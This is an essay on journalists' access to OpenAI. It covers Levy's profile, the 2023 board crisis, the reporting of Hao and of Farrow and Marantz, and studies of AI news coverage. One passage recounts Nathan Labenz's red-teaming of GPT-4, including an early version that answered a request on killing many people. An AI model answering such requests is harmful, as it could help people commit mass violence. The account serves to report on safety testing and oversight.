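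Levy could probably have reported older stories more easily. Employees had threatened to quit over the bidding idea years before, and people who have left a company can be freer to talk. He might also have found out who owned the Startup Fund, since legal ownership usually leaves paperwork, although even the directors needed months to understand the arrangement.

Three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left OpenAI's board in 2023. Their departures were public all along, and Fortune (2023) reported them the day after the firing. Mowshowitz counts all three as allies of Altman, and OpenAI did not replace them. The board fell from nine members to six, namely Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders. If the outsiders agreed, they needed only one insider to dismiss the chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously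 friendly with Altman, and that removing Altman had not seemed feasible before the departures. A reporter who counted the seats could have told readers that Altman's job was less secure than it looked, but could not have told them that Sutskever would be the fourth vote.

### The tester who kept quiet

There was some evidence outside OpenAI that the board was not watching the company closely. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, written during the crisis, Nathan Labenz recalls getting early access to GPT-4 in August 2022, when his company was an OpenAI customer. He joined the red team and tested the model for two months, often 80 hours a week.

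Labenz thought the project was inadequate. Only half of the about 30 testers were engaged, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. A version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. He supported releasing GPT-4 anyway, but warned that its successors might be too dangerous without better controls. When OpenAI would not tell him what conditions a model had to meet before release, he went to a board member.

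The director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but had not used it. This astonished Labenz, who had been using it for more than two months as a customer. OpenAI then removed him from the red team for talking to people outside the company, and told the director not to trust him. She thanked him for the feedback and said she would raise it internally.

Labenz's account bears on the safety case that Levy passed on in his newsletter interview, that OpenAI tested each model more than the last. It doesn't contradict that claim, because 30 half-engaged testers may still have been more than GPT-3 got, but it gives some idea of how much testing OpenAI did. It is also believable, because Labenz was not hostile to OpenAI. By November 2023, he thought the company had struck an impressive balance between spreading its technology and investing in safety.

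Labenz considered going to a major news organisation in 2022 but decided against it, partly, he says, because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. Sources can fear losing access just as reporters do, though critics of access journalism concentrate on the reporters. Labenz had a podcast on which he discussed OpenAI's releases, so he was not hard to find, but a reporter would still have needed some reason to ask him about the board.

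### Asking the right person

Newton came closer than most. After the profile appeared, and less than two months before the firing, he interviewed Toner on stage at the Code Conference. He asked whether she would really use the board's power to stop OpenAI from building AGI, and she demurred.

Newton learned nothing about any dispute with Altman, although Toner already had several of the grievances she later described. The exchange is limited evidence of how well she hid them. Newton admits that he worded the question badly, and it was about halting research, not whether she trusted the chief executive. A conference stage is also a poor place for a director to confide in anyone. But he had asked the right person about the right subject, the board's power over the company, and still got no hint of what was coming.

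Newton got no warning from Altman either. He and his podcast co-host interviewed Altman on Wednesday 15 November, at Altman's suggestion, and asked about copyright, building AI responsibly and worst-case scenarios. Four directors voted to fire Altman the next day. Even in a longer interview, Altman could hardly have warned Newton, because the directors were hiding their plans from Altman above all.

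Altman was also hard to pin down on things he did know. David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, said that speaking to him for a radio programme in 2023 was "like interviewing a cloud". Levy had the same trouble when he pressed Altman about AGI.

### Why missing the crisis proves little

Almost everyone missed that something was wrong at OpenAI, so it seems unfair to fault the profile for missing it too, even though Levy spent so much time there. WilmerHale found that the board had given key stakeholders no advance notice of the firing. The directors did not expect to destabilise the company, and Sutskever did not think the staff would feel strongly either way. A journalist writing ten weeks earlier could hardly have predicted what would happen over the weekend after the firing, since the people who planned it could not.

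Reporters who were asking hard questions about OpenAI also missed the boardroom plot, so Levy's missing it does not show whether he was sceptical or credulous. Reporting it would not have shown much either, because a flatterer can get a tip about such a plot as easily as a critic can, and perhaps more easily if the flatterer knows more people at the company.

The outcome also depended on later events. In early September, Altman had not yet tried to remove Toner from the board, Sutskever had not yet approached her, and the outside directors had not yet asked for screenshots. If Altman had not tried to remove her, he might have kept his job without interruption, and the profile would look no worse now than when it was published.

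A fairer test of reporting from that summer is whether it examined the board's ability to check what Altman said. A reporter didn't need inside knowledge of a plot to ask the directors how they found out about ChatGPT, or whether they had used GPT-4 before its release. The directors might well have refused to answer, but the reporter could have printed the refusal.

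## Do reporters with less access, or a harder approach, find out more?

Other reporters have written harsher accounts of OpenAI than Levy did, with very different amounts of access. Karen Hao spent three days in the company's office in August 2019 for her MIT Technology Review profile, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (2020). She then wrote a book, *Empire of AI* (2025), mostly without OpenAI's help. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had Altman's cooperation for their New Yorker investigation of April 2026.

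| Work | Access | Sources | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's profile | Three days in the office | Nearly three dozen interviews | About six months from visit to publication | OpenAI refused to speak to Hao for three years |
| *Empire of AI* | OpenAI withdrew an invitation to its office | Over 250 people, including more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff; memos and Slack messages | At least 18 months | Hao had to find staff without the company's help |
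| New Yorker investigation | Repeated interviews with Altman | Over 100 people; internal memos and notes | About 18 months | No known loss of access |

### Three days in the office

Hao was new to journalism, and her editor suggested the profile. In an interview with Cadwalladr (2026), *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, she recalled expecting a warm welcome from a nonprofit that called itself transparent, but OpenAI tightly controlled what she could see and whom she could talk to. At her first meeting, she asked Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem in particular. Brockman paused for about 12 seconds. Hao had thought the question was easy and took the pause as a bad sign. The pause is weak evidence, since a person might reasonably stop to think about such a big question, but it led her to ask more questions.

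Hao went on to interview employees, former employees, collaborators and outside experts. Many insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reports her main finding, that OpenAI behaved differently in private from how it described itself in public. She thought competition and the need for money had worn away OpenAI's commitment to openness, and that the company was obsessed with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff.

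Some of Hao's findings resemble Levy's. She reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half expected it within 15 years. The Next Web's summary of her profile mentions the "quasi-religious quality" of OpenAI's charter, and Levy wrote about cults and believers three and a half years later. The two reporters had very different relationships with the industry, so their agreement makes the comparison to religion more credible.

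Hao later learned that Altman had emailed the staff about her article. In her paraphrase, he told them that it was bad and would affect fundraising, but that they should prove her wrong through good work and not start a public fight that would draw more attention to the article. OpenAI then stopped talking to her, which is just what critics of access journalism say companies do. Hao was alarmed enough to wonder whether she had misunderstood her job. Her mentors told her that when a company closes one door, another is always open.

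### Was the profile fair?

Some readers thought the profile's tone was much harsher than its findings justified. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, former president of a leading AI research association and past critic of OpenAI, said it read like a hit piece but revealed nothing to warrant one. He had a point. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company months before Hao's visit, so its interest in money was already public, and it is hardly scandalous for a research lab to guard its work.

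But a lab that calls itself OpenAI invites complaints about secrecy. Another reader who disliked the tone made this argument, and also accused the company of hype. OpenAI had announced, without a "we hope", that it and Microsoft would build a platform "which will scale to AGI". Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* called Hao's report illuminating, and Elon Musk responded to the report by calling for transparency and regulation. Hao thinks she was "honestly quite nice to them". Her complaint about secrecy has held up well, because OpenAI later stopped publishing much of how it built its models.

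One of the unhappy readers wanted others to be especially careful with Hao in future, and argued that journalists who write uncharitable things should get fewer invitations and less information. People rarely defend punishing journalists by withholding access so openly. The practice might improve journalism if companies punished only unfair articles, but a company has as much reason to punish an accurate article that hurts its fundraising.

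### The book

OpenAI's communications team invited Hao to interview employees at its headquarters for *Empire of AI*, then withdrew the invitation, according to Deck's *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025). She still found many employees to interview. While the board crisis was still fresh, she and Charlie Warzel published an article in The Atlantic based on interviews with ten current and former employees, as Tech Policy Press noted. The book contains the kind of detail that reporters usually get by being present. At two company retreats, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy that represented a deceitful superintelligence. Staff liked to say that the secret of their technology, making everything bigger, would fit on a grain of rice.

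Hao also interviewed people outside OpenAI. In Nairobi she met Mophat Okinyi, whose employer had a contract to help OpenAI build a filter for harmful text. He had to review 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month, some generated by OpenAI's own models, for less than $13 a day. He became depressed, and his wife left him. Another worker in Kenya, Winnie, labelled data for a platform owned by Scale AI, a contractor to many AI companies. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* reports that she told Hao she would wait months for a task and then work for 22 hours straight.

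A reporter could spend a year in OpenAI's San Francisco office without meeting either of them. Access can limit a story in this way even when the reporter doesn't flatter the company. A company that grants access offers its own researchers and executives as the subject, and a reporter with limited time will naturally write about them.

Reporting from a distance has drawbacks too. Hao told Scientific American that AGI is a "faith-based idea" rather than a scientific one, and cited a survey in which roughly 75 percent of long-standing AI researchers outside industry did not think the field was on the path to it. AI has progressed so quickly since then that her dismissal already looks like a mistake, one that Levy, who spent his time among believers, did not make.

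### Interviewing Altman with the memos in hand

Farrow wrote on X that he had investigated OpenAI and Altman for a year and a half, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. In the WNYC Studios interview, David Remnick, the New Yorker's editor, said the reporters had talked to Altman six times. Farrow said it was more than a dozen, apparently counting the fact-checking. Crooked Media's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* also gives the higher figure.

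Remnick edited Farrow and Marantz's article, one of the most damaging about Altman. He had got little out of Altman in 2023, and thought the two reporters had done better because they had "much greater time and much greater access". They also had documents and the recollections of many colleagues, which must have made it harder for Altman to answer in generalities.

Much of their reporting on 2023 concerned Altman's honesty with his board, but they also covered recent events. In February 2026 the US government banned its agencies from using Anthropic's AI after the company refused to let the Pentagon use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Marantz said Altman publicly supported Anthropic's position while privately negotiating for the same contract. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), discusses the article's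 concerns about possible fraud and about Altman's dealings in the Gulf.

The reporters also spent months on lurid rumours about Altman's private life and found no evidence for them. Farrow said he received more than half a dozen calls about such claims from government officials, investment firms and rivals. Intermediaries for Musk, some of them on his payroll, had compiled dossiers. A reporter who avoids relying on a company's press office can end up relying on its enemies, who promote their own version of events. Farrow and Marantz had time to check those claims, but a reporter on a daily deadline would not.

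Farrow denies that the article was a hit piece and says he finished it without thinking of Altman as a villain. Altman benefited from cooperating, since the reporters rejected the worst rumours about him and published his explanation of his conduct. This may be why he agreed to a dozen conversations with an investigative reporter.

### What made the difference?

Lack of access cannot explain why these works differ from a friendly company portrait, because Hao was allowed inside OpenAI in 2019, and Farrow and Marantz had more of Altman's time than most reporters could hope for. All three works draw on a large number of witnesses, many of whom the company did not choose, and this is the most plausible explanation for their findings. But Levy says he talks to outsiders and critics too, and these works differ from his in several other ways.

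Documents may partly explain why some reporters found out more. Hao's book and the New Yorker article both drew on internal records, and Sutskever almost certainly wrote his memo after Levy's profile came out. Time may be another reason, though Hao needed only about six months for her first article.

The board crisis may matter more than anything the reporters did. It gave employees something urgent to talk about, and several of the people involved later left and had less to lose. But some insiders were willing to talk long before it. OpenAI had only around 100 employees in 2019, and Hao still found enough people inside and outside the company to fill a critical profile. They told her about its culture and secrecy. It is much less certain that anyone would have told a reporter before the crisis that the chief executive was misleading the board.

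Hao's reporting is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because she covered OpenAI first with access and then without it. Her book tells readers far more than her profile did, but it is also far longer. In the five years between them, OpenAI released ChatGPT, fired Altman and took him back, and Hao became an experienced reporter with many more contacts.

These examples are also a skewed sample, because they are well known for having found something. A reporter who is refused access and learns nothing may never publish, so nobody counts the failure. A proper test of the effect of access would require a company to admit a random half of a group of equally good reporters who wanted to visit, and a press office is unlikely to agree to that.

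### Counting articles

Researchers have more often studied large samples of AI news. In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, examined AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024), it found that industry led the debate ahead of academics and politicians, and that journalists rarely questioned whether AI would solve the problems companies said it would. A related study of 30 years of British and American news found that the ten most cited AI experts received 70 percent of the attention, and that experts from industry did better than academics.

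These findings are out of date because they describe the press before ChatGPT. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They used software to label the situations that sentences about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. The share in which AI was the source of danger rose from 35 to 64 percent by one reader's count, and from 31 to 67.5 percent by the other's.

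In *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Piper and Pearman compared 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state the moral of each story and reduce it to keywords, which they sorted into caution and innovation. North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than stories from the other regions.

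Much of that gap reflects a general gloominess. North American articles were also more negative in a comparison set of 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. Once Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each AI story was, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points. In fact the North American outlets were less negative in their AI stories, at 33.1 percent, than in the comparison articles, at 40.8 percent. (The comparison is a little awkward, because the published prompts asked the models how each article portrayed AI, even when AI was barely in it.)

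The Reuters Institute looked at who was driving the coverage, while Piper and Pearman looked at its tone, so their findings don't show that a press captured in 2018 has since become independent. An article can be frightening from start to finish and still quote only AI executives. Altman himself used to warn people about AI. Marantz describes his early pitch as a plea for regulation because what he was building was so dangerous, and thinks it worked very well as a sales pitch. A reporter who printed it unchecked would have written a cautionary story that repeated the company's own message.

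An article's tone and keywords can't show whether the reporter checked anything. Piper and Pearman's caution keywords also include "safety", "responsibility", "trust" and "transparency", so an article praising OpenAI's commitment to safety could count as cautionary. A cheerful article about a medical tool might draw on independent doctors and trial data.

Counting names is also an imperfect way to identify sources. Hernandes and Corsi studied 3,560 articles from 13 Brazilian news outlets, published between July 2023 and February 2024, and found that 15 of the 20 most frequent names were connected to big technology companies. OpenAI appeared 2,536 times and Altman 1,070 times. But their software counted mentions, so an exposé of OpenAI would have added to the total just as a press release would. Their reading of sample articles and the large share of coverage about new products are better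 evidence of corporate influence. On the busiest day in the sample, 19 of 53 articles were about the Brazilian launch of Bard, Google's chatbot.

To test the charge of access journalism directly, researchers would have to record who supplied each important claim in an article, whether that person had a stake in it, and whether the reporter had confirmed it elsewhere. That would take patient reading and, for many claims, asking the reporter.

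### Wired in 2026

Wired itself has moved towards reporting that doesn't depend on its subjects granting access. In June 2026 Greenwell interviewed Tim Marchman, the magazine's senior director of science, politics and security, at an event for CJR's special issue on access. She said he loves accountability journalism, especially scoops about the ties between the government and technology leaders. Marchman and Leah Feiger, the senior politics editor, greatly expanded the politics staff. Their reporters identified young engineers who were helping Musk take over parts of the federal government, and revealed that a 25-year-old linked to Musk had direct access to the federal payment system.

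Hao told Cadwalladr that access journalism remains hugely common because news organisations are short of money and need the scoops it brings to attract subscribers. Wired's growth suggests that scoops obtained without a company's approval can attract subscribers too. But the magazine gained its new subscribers in a year when Musk was constantly in the news, and fewer readers may pay for the same approach from a publication covering a company that is in the news less.
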